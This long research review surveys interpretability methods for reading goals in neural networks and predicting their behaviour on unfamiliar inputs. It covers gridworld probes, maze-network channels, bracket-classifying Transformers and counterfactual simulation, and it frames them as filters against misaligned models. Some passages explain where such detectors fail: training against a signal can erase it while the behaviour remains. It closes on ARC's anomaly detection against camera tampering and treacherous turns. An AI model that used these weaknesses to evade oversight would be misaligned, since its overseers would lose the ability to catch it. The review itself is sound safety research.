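Researchers looking for goals in a language model need a definition of a goal that does not depend on whether the model truly intends anything. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) defines a goal as an internal state that the model commits to before acting, can achieve in different ways, and keeps active while it acts. The paper applies this definition to the sub-goals of coding tasks.

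Older measures of goal-directedness rely on behaviour. One measures how well an assumed goal predicts an agent's actions, and another compares the agent's performance with what its abilities would allow. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent's goal. They therefore checked the actions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B against the model's internal representation of its task.

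The model had to move to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15, given as text. A probe used the model's activations to label every square as agent, goal, wall or open floor, with around 70 per cent accuracy. It placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its real position. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map, and the model made one of them 82.5 per cent of the time on average. Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. Those mistakes could come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

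But the real grid predicted about 87 per cent of the model's moves, slightly more than the decoded grid did. Arghal and colleagues suggest that they lost information by reducing a blurred location to a single square. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate squares, but this also makes any move more likely to count as right.

They also tried to read a whole sequence of moves at once. From activations at the end of the model's written reasoning, a decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time. The best result for predicting all of the next five moves correctly was 7.3 per cent, using activations from before the reasoning. Guessing would give about 0.1 per cent, so the activations contain some information about later moves, but a filter could not forecast much with it.

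Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, extended this work to a grid with a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate where the model "believed" it was, inferred from its choices how much it valued each state, and measured how far each action fell short:

$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

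Here $\hat q$ is the decoded belief about the current state $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and $g$ is the inferred value of a state. If $R$ is zero, the model took the best action according to its estimated beliefs and values. The average $R$ fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, so reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with those estimates. However, the estimate of its values is poor, as it predicted only 45.2 per cent of the model's actions in unfamiliar states after reasoning, with four actions to choose from.

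In the same study, a readout of the activations predicted fairly well how decided the model was about its next move. Yet when the researchers pushed those activations towards a chosen action, the model switched to it in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as for a push in a random direction. This is a somewhat unfair test of whether readable information controls behaviour, because the readout measured how decided the model was, not which action it favoured. Still, Arghal and colleagues had similar difficulty, and could shift their model's actions by patching only when they patched every layer at once. Changing the written reasoning worked much better. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched unless it already strongly favoured an action.

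In both studies, the prompt gives the model its goal. A probe that finds the goal square shows that the model has understood where it should go, but a model with a different goal of its own would need to understand this too. The behavioural tests came closer to showing a goal that nobody assigned. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key on some grids, and the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. When there were two equally short paths, it did so in 67.3 per cent of runs. They think the model may have learned from its training data that keys mean progress in a game. Their probes would not have revealed this tendency in advance, because the probes looked for the agent, the goal, the walls and the next moves.

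### Cheese-tracking channels in a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network whose goal had gone wrong. It was one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five area. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

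About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers looked through them and found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was. To test these 11, they replaced their values with those from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, though they seem to carry a little other information.

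Next, the researchers changed a single number out of 32,768, in one of the 11 channels. The network often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Their score was the average probability per step (a geometric mean) of walking straight to the chosen square. On 13-by-13 mazes, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The network was hard to steer towards squares far from the route to the corner, whichever method they used.

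When the researchers copied in values from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the network ignored this imaginary cheese, much as it ignores real cheese there. Someone trying to read the network's goal can therefore learn from these channels where the cheese is, but other parts of the network determine whether it goes to get the cheese.

Mini and colleagues could partly predict the network's choice from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. They fitted a simple statistical model to these distances in about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose, and it predicted the choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps, which suggests that the network is more likely to head for cheese that is close in a straight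 line, even when the path to it is long. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues.

### One goal or several

If a model has one goal that an inspector can separate from the rest of the network, reading that goal should predict much of the model's behaviour in new situations. In the maze network, however, an inspector who found the 11 channels and concluded that the network's goal was to reach the cheese would have been right in only 71.4 per cent of those mazes, the share in which it did so. Taking the context into account raises the accuracy by 11 percentage points but still leaves more than a sixth of the choices unexplained.

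A defender of the single-goal view could reply that the network has one goal, a score that rises with closeness to both the cheese and the corner. People often trade two things off without having two separate sets of values. The statistical model of the three distances is a rule of this kind, and if the network contains such a rule, an inspector could try to find it.

Some combined score can describe almost any behaviour afterwards, so this reply helps the filter only if the score matches something inside the network. The interventions fit that only partly. Mini and colleagues took the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the network away.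 If the network simply weighed two attractions, adding and subtracting should both have changed its behaviour, unless the signals were already as strong as they could get. The researchers could also reduce the pull of the cheese and increase the pull of the corner at once without the edits interfering, as one would expect of two separate mechanisms.

The studies support the view that networks can have several goals that depend on context, but they don't show that this is normal. Mini and colleagues found mostly consistent behaviour across more than a dozen maze networks, but these shared one design and one task. Training on that task could also leave a network with two goals, because going to the cheese and going to the corner earned nearly the same reward. The Sokoban agent looks more like a system with one goal, and its levels always marked the targets clearly. Language models train on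 far more varied material, and the useless key suggests that they too can become attracted to things unrelated to the goal in the prompt.

If a network has several goals, an inspector needs to know what triggers each one. Mini and colleagues learned this by running the maze network in thousands of mazes with the cheese moved, but the filter should make such trials unnecessary. A developer could reject the network because it contains a mechanism that seeks the corner, but would need to know that nothing in deployment will trigger that mechanism before approving it.

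## Predicting which rule a model will follow outside its training data

A filter that does without such trials has to predict what a model will do on new inputs from its internals on familiar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is possible in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained hundreds of small networks that did about equally well on familiar data but behaved differently on new data, and tried to predict each network's behaviour on the new data from its attention patterns. The project began as a workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024).

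Most of these networks classify strings of brackets, so they have no goals in any interesting sense. Their developers would still face the CoinRun problem, because two rules score the same in training but give different answers afterwards.

### Equal-count and nested

Each input is a string of $n$ round brackets, and the network labels it True or False. Let $o(j)$ be the number of opening brackets among the first $j$ symbols and $c(j)$ the number of closing brackets. Under the *equal-count* rule, a string is True if

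$$o(n)=c(n).$$

The *nested* rule adds a second condition:

$$o(j)\ge c(j)\quad\text{for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n.$$

With both conditions, every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match. The string `())(()` shows the difference:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Openings so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
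| Closings so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string has three brackets of each kind, so it is True under equal-count. But its first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. The second closing bracket has nothing to close, whatever comes later, so the string is False under nested. Li and colleagues call a position where closings outnumber openings a *violation*.

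Half of the training strings satisfied both rules, like `(())`, and half satisfied neither, like `(()(`, so a network could label them all correctly by following either rule. To find out which rule each network had learned, the researchers gave it 1,000 strings like `())(()`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't properly nested. They scored the answers by the nested rule, so a network that labels all these strings False gets 100 per cent, and one that follows the equal-count rule gets 0.

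### The 270 bracket networks

The networks were *Transformers*, the design behind most current language models, but tiny ones with at most about 153,000 weights. The researchers varied three training settings, or *hyperparameters*:

- the number of layers (one, two or three)
- the number of attention heads per layer (two or four)
- the strength of *weight decay*, which pulls weights towards zero during training (none, 0.001 or 0.01)

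For each of the 18 combinations, they used five random seeds for the initial weights and three for the order of the data, which makes 270 networks. They trained each network on five passes through 200,000 different strings of up to 40 symbols.

Every network reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on unseen strings of the kind used in training. On the new kind of string, 66 networks scored 0, and 61 of those had a single layer. Only 28 scored 90 per cent or more, and three followed the nested rule perfectly. One-layer networks never learned the nested rule, two-layer networks tended towards it, and three-layer networks varied widely. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards the nested rule but one- and three-layer networks towards the equal-count rule, so a developer could not have picked a setting by assuming that weight decay always favours the same "simpler" rule.

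Chance also affected which rule a network learned. In the most extreme cases, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data shifted the score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points. Retraining with a new seed might therefore produce a network that follows the other rule, though this probably would not have worked for the CoinRun agent.

Li and colleagues take their results to support the view that networks either follow a rule or don't, with little in between. A plot that places networks with similar answers near each other does show clusters, but only 53 per cent of the networks settled at a score of at most 20 per cent or at least 80 per cent on the new strings before training ended. Those that settled on the nested rule often did so long after they had mastered the familiar strings. Someone who inspected a network as soon as its score on the familiar strings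 levelled off might have described a rule that the network later stopped following.

### Heads that track violations

A bracket network gives its answer at a marker that closes the string. There, each attention head distributes its attention over the earlier positions, and a larger share means that it draws more information from that position. Let $a(j)$ be the share that goes to symbol $j$. The head *tracks violations* on a string if some positive threshold $t$ separates the violations from all other positions, in either direction:

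$$a(j)\ge t \iff o(j)<c(j)\qquad\text{or}\qquad a(j)\ge t \iff o(j)\ge c(j).$$

On `())(()`, a head does this if it gives the third symbol more attention than each of the other five, or less than each.

Li and colleagues call a head *hierarchical* if it tracks violations, the positions where closings outnumber openings, on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. Familiar strings of this kind all have unequal counts, since a properly nested string has no violations. Both rules therefore label them False, and a network that follows the equal-count rule needs only the totals to do so. It does not need to separate violations from other positions, so the researchers guessed that a hierarchical head would indicate that the network follows the nested rule.

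Hierarchical heads come in two main types. *Violation-detecting* heads always give more attention to violations. *Sign-matching* heads do so only if the string has more closings than openings. On `()))`, a sign-matching head gives most attention to the third and fourth symbols, which are violations. On `())(((`, which has more openings, it gives the violation less attention than the other symbols. Of the networks with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 81 per cent had only the sign-matching type, 9 per cent only the violation-detecting type, and 8 per cent both.

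### How well the heads predict the rule

The simplest detector predicts that a network will follow the nested rule if at least one of its heads is hierarchical on familiar strings. Li and colleagues tested it on the 180 networks with two or three layers, counting a network as nested if it labelled more than half of the new strings False. Of the networks with such a head, 96 per cent were nested, but the detector found only 68 per cent of the nested networks. The rest presumably apply the rule in some other way, and earlier theoretical work had shown that a Transformer can check nesting with almost uniform attention.

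The consequences of these errors depend on which rule the developer wants. If the developer wants nested and passes only networks with a hierarchical head, 4 per cent of the passed networks are false passes and about a third of the nested networks are rejected. That trade-off may be acceptable. If the developer wants equal-count and passes only networks *without* the head, nearly a third of the nested networks get through. A filter that passes every model in which it finds no sign of a bad goal uses its detector in this second way, which lets more unwanted models through.

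Those figures come from the same networks the researchers had studied to find the signal. In a stricter test, they fitted predictors on some networks to identify members of the nested cluster, then tested them on others. They measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nested network above a randomly chosen non-nested one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Random split (150 networks to fit, 120 to test) | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
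|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the random splits, predictions based on the networks' internals were worse than predictions based on their configuration. Depth and weight decay influence the choice of rule so strongly that you can usually predict which rule a network will follow from the behaviour of similar networks. The random splits also include the one-layer networks, which have no hierarchical heads and do not follow the nested rule, so part of every score in that column comes from easily telling these networks apart from those that follow the nested rule.

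The right-hand column shows results from a test that is closer to the situation of a developer with a new kind of model. The researchers held out all 30 networks that shared one depth and weight decay, and fitted the predictors on the others. Predictions from hyperparameters were then little better than guessing, while the internals were still somewhat predictive. But 0.73 is far below what anyone would want before deploying a dangerous system, and the held-out networks differed only slightly from those used for fitting.

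Among networks with the same depth and weight decay, the presence of a hierarchical head still helped predict a network's score. Excluding one-layer networks and the one combination of depth and weight decay where every network scored above 50 per cent, the median score for networks without a hierarchical head was always at or below the lower quartile for networks with one.

The middle row of the table shows that a standard statistical model did as well as the detector based on an understanding of what the heads track. The statistical model was fitted to five statistics that have nothing to do with nesting, including the centre of a head's attention, the share that falls on the last tenth of the string, and the largest single share. Understanding what the heads track makes a prediction easier to explain and check, but here it did not make the prediction more accurate.

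### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 79 larger Transformers trained to turn English statements into yes/no questions. Each has about 19 million weights, and they differ essentially only in their random seeds. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a network should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary is always the main clause's auxiliary. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", it isn't, and the first-auxiliary rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

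The signal this time is an attention head in the first three of the six layers that, just before the question begins, puts more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head. The researchers report that 76 per cent of these 59 favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences, and that the detector found 85 per cent of all the networks that did. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks, or 67 per cent, favoured the main-clause rule. Keeping only networks with the head would have raised that share to 76 per cent. When used to predict which networks belonged to the hierarchical cluster, the head scored a cross-validated AUROC of 0.76 and the general statistics 0.72.

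Li and colleagues call this head "Main Auxiliary-Detecting", but it may instead detect the first auxiliary, since the main clause's auxiliary is also the first one in every familiar sentence. We can't tell from the familiar data which description is right, just as we couldn't tell from the CoinRun levels whether the agent was heading for the coin or the wall.

The bracket heads are less prone to this problem, because familiar strings do contain violations and a head has to distinguish those violations from other positions. The question-forming heads predict behaviour mainly because, in this population, they happen to be more common in networks that follow the main-clause rule.

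### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

One possible reason hierarchical heads predict the nested rule is that networks use them to apply it. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any tracking of violations and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

In networks with heads that detected violations on the new strings, this ablation lowered the nested score, as expected if the networks relied on those heads. In networks with heads that were sign-matching on the new strings, it raised the score, even though these heads were about as good a sign of the nested rule as the violation-detecting ones. The researchers found the same pattern, with smaller effects, when they ablated one head at a time. They also found it when they replaced each head's attention with its average instead of spreading it evenly.

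They considered whether the sign-matching heads might be left over from an early stage of training. They rejected this idea because weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts of a model, made such heads more common. Their two remaining guesses are that the heads are a side effect of learning the nested rule, or that they malfunction on new data.

This result depends on sorting the heads by what they do on the new strings. When the researchers instead sorted them by what they do on familiar strings, the only ones a filter would have, ablating either type tended to lower the nested score. Part of the explanation may be that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings behaved differently on the new ones. All the new strings end with equal counts, so a sign-matching head should attend more to the positions that are not violations, but these heads consistently attended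 more to the violations. None of the heads that detected violations on familiar strings switched the other way. An inspector who correctly described a sign-matching head on familiar strings could therefore have a one-in-four chance of being wrong about what it does on new ones, even if the prediction about the whole network held.

A filter that only passes or discards models can use a predictive head even if the head does not cause the behaviour. The danger comes when developers remove the head or train against it. A developer who wanted the network to follow equal-count and removed a sign-matching head could easily make it follow nested more closely. Training against the signal could remove the head and leave the rule in place, which is the risk in Hubinger's gold-coin example. In the question-forming networks, ablating the predictive heads changed performance on new sentences by less than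 one percentage point on average, so removing them would have destroyed the warning sign with little effect on behaviour.

Ablation on familiar data was also a poor guide to what the networks relied on with new data. Spreading attention evenly in the bracket networks reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but the effects on new strings were often large. The two effects had a correlation of 0.24. A low correlation isn't very surprising when one of the effects is nearly always close to zero. Still, a developer who switched off a suspicious mechanism in these networks, saw no change on familiar inputs and decided that it was harmless would often have been wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup mechanisms that make up for the loss on familiar data but become unreliable on new data.

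### The first-symbol networks

The researchers designed the experiment to distinguish between two rules, but some networks followed a third. In the plot of answers to the new strings, 18 networks formed a separate, tight cluster. These networks labelled a string True if it began with an opening bracket and False if it began with a closing one. This *first-symbol* rule gives the same answer as equal-count on `())(()` and the same answer as nested on `)()(`.

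None of these networks could have used this rule on familiar strings. It gets all the True strings right but only half of the False ones, so its accuracy is about 75 per cent. These networks had an accuracy of at least 99 per cent. They had evidently learned something better for familiar strings and fell back on the first symbol when the strings changed.

All 18 first-symbol networks had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60 per cent of the networks with that configuration. Li and colleagues think the rule comes from a *vestigial circuit*, a mechanism that was useful early in training and that the network later learned to suppress, but only on familiar data. Two observations support this. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay ended up with equal-count, and many one-layer networks that finished with equal-count had earlier scored about 55 per cent on the new strings,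 as first-symbol networks do. The researchers could examine individual answers at only five saved checkpoints per network, so they can't be sure what happened between them. Some deeper networks also scored about 55 per cent for a time without following the first symbol, so the score alone isn't enough to identify the rule.

The hierarchical-head detector does not reveal the third rule. One-layer networks have no hierarchical heads, so the detector correctly classifies all 18 as not nested. A developer who took "not nested" to mean "equal-count" would pass all 18, and these networks would then mislabel about 55 per cent of the new strings. The held-out scores don't reflect this mistake, because they measure only whether a network is in the nested cluster.

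Li and colleagues discovered the first-symbol networks by comparing answers on the new strings, but a filter is supposed to work without that information. A detector trained to distinguish an aligned goal from one suspected alternative would have the same weakness. It might be accurate for those two goals but uninformative about a model that has some other goal, or one that switches to a discarded habit when its inputs change.

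### Learning the prediction from a population

Interpretability researchers usually judge an explanation by intervening on the component it names. Li and colleagues argue for judging it instead by how well it predicts what the model will do with unseen inputs. They compare this with genetics, where researchers linked red hair to pain sensitivity and the effects of painkillers by studying many people, without first tracing the mechanism. They also point out that explanations often pass an intervention test but fail to transfer to new data, as their own ablations illustrate.

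The weakness of this approach as a filter is that it needs a population of models whose behaviour in the new situation is already known. The researchers knew that hierarchical heads indicate the nested rule because they had already run their networks on the new strings. A developer can do the same for behaviour that is safe to provoke. For behaviour that appears only once a model has the chance to do serious damage, there may be no earlier models with known outcomes, and if there were, the developer could perhaps screen for the behaviour directly. A detector calibrated on small or harmless models would have to work on large and dangerous ones. In the bracket experiment, the head detector's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when it was tested at an unseen depth and weight decay.

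A causal account might carry over better to new situations, since it would explain why the internals and the behaviour go together. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report that features with a causal role were the most robust predictors in their tests. Li and colleagues don't claim that correlation always predicts better, and they call the separation between prediction and causation in the bracket networks an existence proof, not a general result.

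They also acknowledge that they knew the candidate rules in advance, had a clear test for each, and could train hundreds of networks. They expect single attention heads to have a less isolated role in larger models, and interpretable structure to be harder to find when nobody knows what kinds of generalisation to look for. But they expect random variation between training runs to matter less at scale. This might mean that fewer surprising rules appear, but it would also give researchers less variation to learn from.

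*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is more critical of attention patterns in general. It rates four families of interpretability methods on whether their claims can be proved wrong, hold up when repeated, and predict behaviour. Attention is the only one that fails on all three, while probes and sparse dictionaries get a "maybe" for prediction. The bracket results are a counterexample to attention's failing rating on prediction, though only in toy networks.

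### Related predictions in 2026

Several groups attempted similar predictions in other settings in 2026, though none of the studies below repeats the bracket experiment. Two of them concern image classifiers. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) measured how a network's activations for each class of familiar image spread out. Networks that compressed these activations too much tended to have less useful features for classes they had never seen. The researchers then compared two published sets of weights for each of a range of standard architectures. Their measures correctly predicted which set would transfer better in 73 per cent of 126 comparisons, while choosing the set with higher accuracy on familiar images was right in 37 per cent. Nearly all of these comparisons were cases in which the two methods disagreed,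 which makes the gap look larger than it is.

Chou and colleagues measured transfer by training a new final layer for each new set of classes, but a filter has to predict what an unmodified model will do. When they ran unmodified networks on corrupted versions of the familiar images, the geometric measures lost their advantage, and ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, did predict the accuracy of unmodified networks. For each class, they extracted the *circuit* that produces the network's answer, meaning a small set of its units and connections, and did this separately for different styles of image, such as photographs and sketches. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one style and the circuit for class $j$ in another, and there are $k$ classes, their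 score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}S_{ii}-\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}S_{ij}.$$

A network scores high if it recognises each class the same way across styles and keeps different classes apart. The researchers trained 48 classifiers on three styles and ranked them by this score. The ranking correlated at 0.88 with the networks' accuracy on a fourth style, compared with 0.73 for a ranking by accuracy on familiar images.

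With only one training style, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52, because there were no differences between styles left to compare. CoinRun is a similar case, since training held the factor that mattered constant. The score also predicts only how often a network will be right, but a developer worried about misalignment needs to know what it will do when it is wrong. Banerjee and colleagues recommend using the score to supplement ordinary validation.

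Work on language models has produced weaker predictions. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, increased one trait at a time in three models and measured how 23 other traits changed. Some side effects would be hard to guess, such as that training models to be more cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. The best predictor of how fine-tuning would change one model was how the same fine-tuning changed the other two, with a rank correlation of 0.71. This method again relies on models whose outcomes are known, and it uses their behaviour instead of their internals. Forecasts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had no access to the results, reached only about 0.35. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model once, so they cannot tell how much the results would vary with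 the random seed.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging result for reading a model's internals. AI agents predicted how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour, and those with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than those that had only read the transcript.

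## Predicting failures on particular unfamiliar inputs

A developer who doesn't know which rule a model has learned may still be able to tell when its answer is likely to be wrong. Huang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. They first established how the model solves a task when it answers correctly, then checked whether it was still solving the task that way on each new input.

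### Locating a variable in the price-range task

One of their tasks asks whether an item's price falls within a given range, for example whether an item that costs 7 dollars is between 5 and 10 dollars. If $q$ is the price and $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper bounds, the right answer is yes when

$$[l<q]\wedge[q<u]$$

and no otherwise. Earlier interpretability research suggested that a language model makes these two comparisons separately and then combines the results. The researchers adopted this account and looked for the place in the network that holds the result of each comparison.

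Their method, *distributed alignment search*, finds a small set of directions in the activations that carry one variable. For the lower-bound check, it works like this:

1. Take two prompts that the model answers correctly. In the *base* prompt, the range is 5 to 10 dollars and the item costs 7, so the answer is yes. In the *source* prompt, the item costs 3 dollars and fails the lower-bound check.
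2. Run the model on both prompts and record its activations at one place in the network, $r_{base}$ and $r_{src}$.
3. Replace the part of the base activations that lies along the chosen directions with the same part of the source activations:

$$r_{inv}=(I-Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{base}+Q^{\top}Q\,r_{src}$$

where the rows of $Q$ are the directions and $I$ is the identity matrix.

4. Let the model finish the base prompt with the new activations. If the directions carry the lower-bound check, the answer should change from yes to no.

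Gradient descent adjusts $Q$ over thousands of such pairs to minimise

$$\ell_Q=\mathbb{E}\big[-y_{cf}\cdot\log y_{inv}\big]$$

where $y_{cf}$ is the answer that the two-comparison account predicts after the swap, and $y_{inv}$ is the model's actual output. The share of pairs in which the two agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. The researchers located the lower-bound check around layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check around layers 11 and 12, in both cases at the whole-number part of the item's price.

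### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Suppose the question gives the prices in pounds, and the model answers yes. If it reached this answer in the usual way, both checks must have passed. *Counterfactual simulation* tests this with a *verified set* of familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. The researchers take a verified prompt in which the item fails only the lower-bound check, so the model answered no. They replace the lower-bound part of its activations with the same part from the pounds prompt. If the model handled the pounds prompt in the usual way, the answer should change to yes.

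They repeat this with $k$ verified prompts, and test the upper-bound check in the same way. The score for a check is the share of swaps that produce the expected answer:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i=y_i\big]$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer after the swap into prompt $i$, and $y_i$ is the answer that the account predicts. A low score suggests that the model reached its original answer in some other way, so the method predicts that this answer is wrong. A single swap would be unreliable because the rest of the activations, $B$, also affects the output. Averaging over many prompts estimates how the output $Y$ depends on the located variable $V$ alone:

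$$P(Y\mid V)=\mathbb{E}_B\big[P(Y\mid V,B)\big]$$

*Value probing* is cheaper because it needs no swaps. The researchers train a classifier on the verified set to read the variable's value from the located directions. Its score for a new input is the probability of the most likely value:

$$s(x)=\max_i\,\tau_i(x)$$

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.98 that the item passes the lower-bound check, the method predicts a correct answer. If it gives 0.52, the activations are close to the boundary between passing and failing, or perhaps unlike those in the verified set, and the method predicts a mistake. One weakness is that a linear classifier can also be very confident about activations far from its training data.

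### Results on familiar and changed inputs

Huang and colleagues used five tasks and made two kinds of change to each:

- In the price-range task, they changed the currency or added typos.
- In a task about names, two people are at work and one of them decides to give something away. The model has to name the other person. The researchers replaced common US names with those of ancient Chinese poets, or reworded the task as a question about a story.
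- In a geography task, the model supplies the country for a city. They changed the language of the prompt, or took both of the example cities in it from one country.
- In a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, they relabelled the options Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta, or added a fifth option stating that the correct answer was A.
- In an instruction-following task, the prompt tells the model to act as if it knows nothing about the Harry Potter books, then asks which book a passage comes from. A correct answer does not reveal the book. They used longer passages or reworded the question.

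None of these changes affects the right answer, but the researchers chose ones that lowered the model's accuracy, by between 1 and 27 percentage points.

They compared their methods with *confidence scores*, which use the probability the model gives to its own output, and with probes trained on correct and wrong answers. One probe used the activations at the last token (word or part of a word) of the prompt. Another used the "background", the part of the activations outside the located directions. They measured how well each method ranked correct answers above wrong ones using AUC-ROC, the same measure as AUROC in the bracket experiments.

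On familiar inputs, counterfactual simulation had no consistent advantage. It scored 0.907 on the price-range task, compared with 0.955 for the last-token probe, and 0.785 on the multiple-choice test, compared with 0.810 for the best confidence score. It did better once the inputs changed:

| Task and change | Best confidence score | Last-token probe | Background probe | Counterfactual simulation |
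|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, other currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.556 | 0.856 |
| Names, Chinese poets | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.541 | 0.997 |
| Geography, other language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.939 |
| Multiple choice, extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.656 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.660 | 0.772 |

The last-token probe's score on the price-range task fell from 0.955 to 0.627 when the researchers changed only the currency sign. A developer who had tested that probe on familiar prompts would have had no reason to expect this drop. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods.

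A further experiment with the geography task tested the methods on larger changes. The model was right 89 per cent of the time when both example cities were in Vietnam and 72 per cent when both were in Suriname. Confidence scores became less useful as the model made more mistakes. The best confidence score fell from 0.933 with the Vietnamese cities to 0.739 with the Surinamese ones, while counterfactual simulation barely changed, scoring 0.932 and 0.931.

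The advantage was smaller where the researchers understood less of the mechanism. For the multiple-choice test, they knew how the model selects an option but not how it works out the answers in algebra or international law. Directions that controlled the model's output better generally also predicted its mistakes better, except among directions with nearly perfect control. Some early layers strongly affected the output but still predicted poorly, probably because the model computes the information they carry just as easily when its final answer is wrong.

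### What the method needs and what it can miss

Counterfactual simulation requires an account of how the model solves the task, which people usually have to propose. It also requires familiar examples with known right answers, but no examples of mistakes, which helps when mistakes are rare. The version that Huang and colleagues tested also assumes that the model encodes the variable linearly in its activations, which may not be true for every concept.

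The method also requires running the model on the new input, because it copies activations from that run. Developers could therefore use it to flag an answer before anyone acts on it, but they can't use it before deployment to find which inputs will cause trouble unless they already have those inputs to try.

The larger problem with using the method to filter out misaligned models is that it predicts whether an answer is correct and doesn't identify what the model is aiming at. It assumes that the mechanism behind correct answers on familiar inputs will also produce correct answers on unfamiliar ones. That is reasonable for comparing prices, where the researchers know the mechanism is correct, but it fails in CoinRun. When the coin is moved, the agent probably still runs to the right by the same mechanism as before. A developer who had identified this as the normal mechanism would find it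 intact and predict success. The same weakness affects any method that assumes a model's usual way of working is the good one.

These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that attention heads can predict a rule without helping to apply it. Huang and colleagues' background probes scored between 0.54 and 0.84 on the changed inputs, so activations outside the known mechanism contain information about whether an answer is right. On the reworded names task, the background probe did better than a probe on the located variable (0.749 against 0.665). A signal that plays no part in producing an answer can predict mistakes as long as it stays correlated with them. A new currency or language can break that correlation, and the developer may have no warning. A signal from the mechanism itself is safer because it should change when the mechanism stops working.

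### Flagging a different mechanism

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has proposed a more ambitious version of the same idea, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Developers flag an output if the model produces it by a different mechanism from the usual one, without first describing what a failure would look like.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains the proposal with an AI system that predicts what sensors will show and chooses actions whose predicted results look good. A camera might show smiling people because an action made people happy or because somebody tampered with the camera. During training, nearly all the predictions that look good do so because the action would make people happy. If the system uses a different internal process to predict the results of tampering, a detector could flag those predictions even though the predicted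 images look the same. ARC thinks the approach may also catch *treacherous turns*, in which a system behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly.

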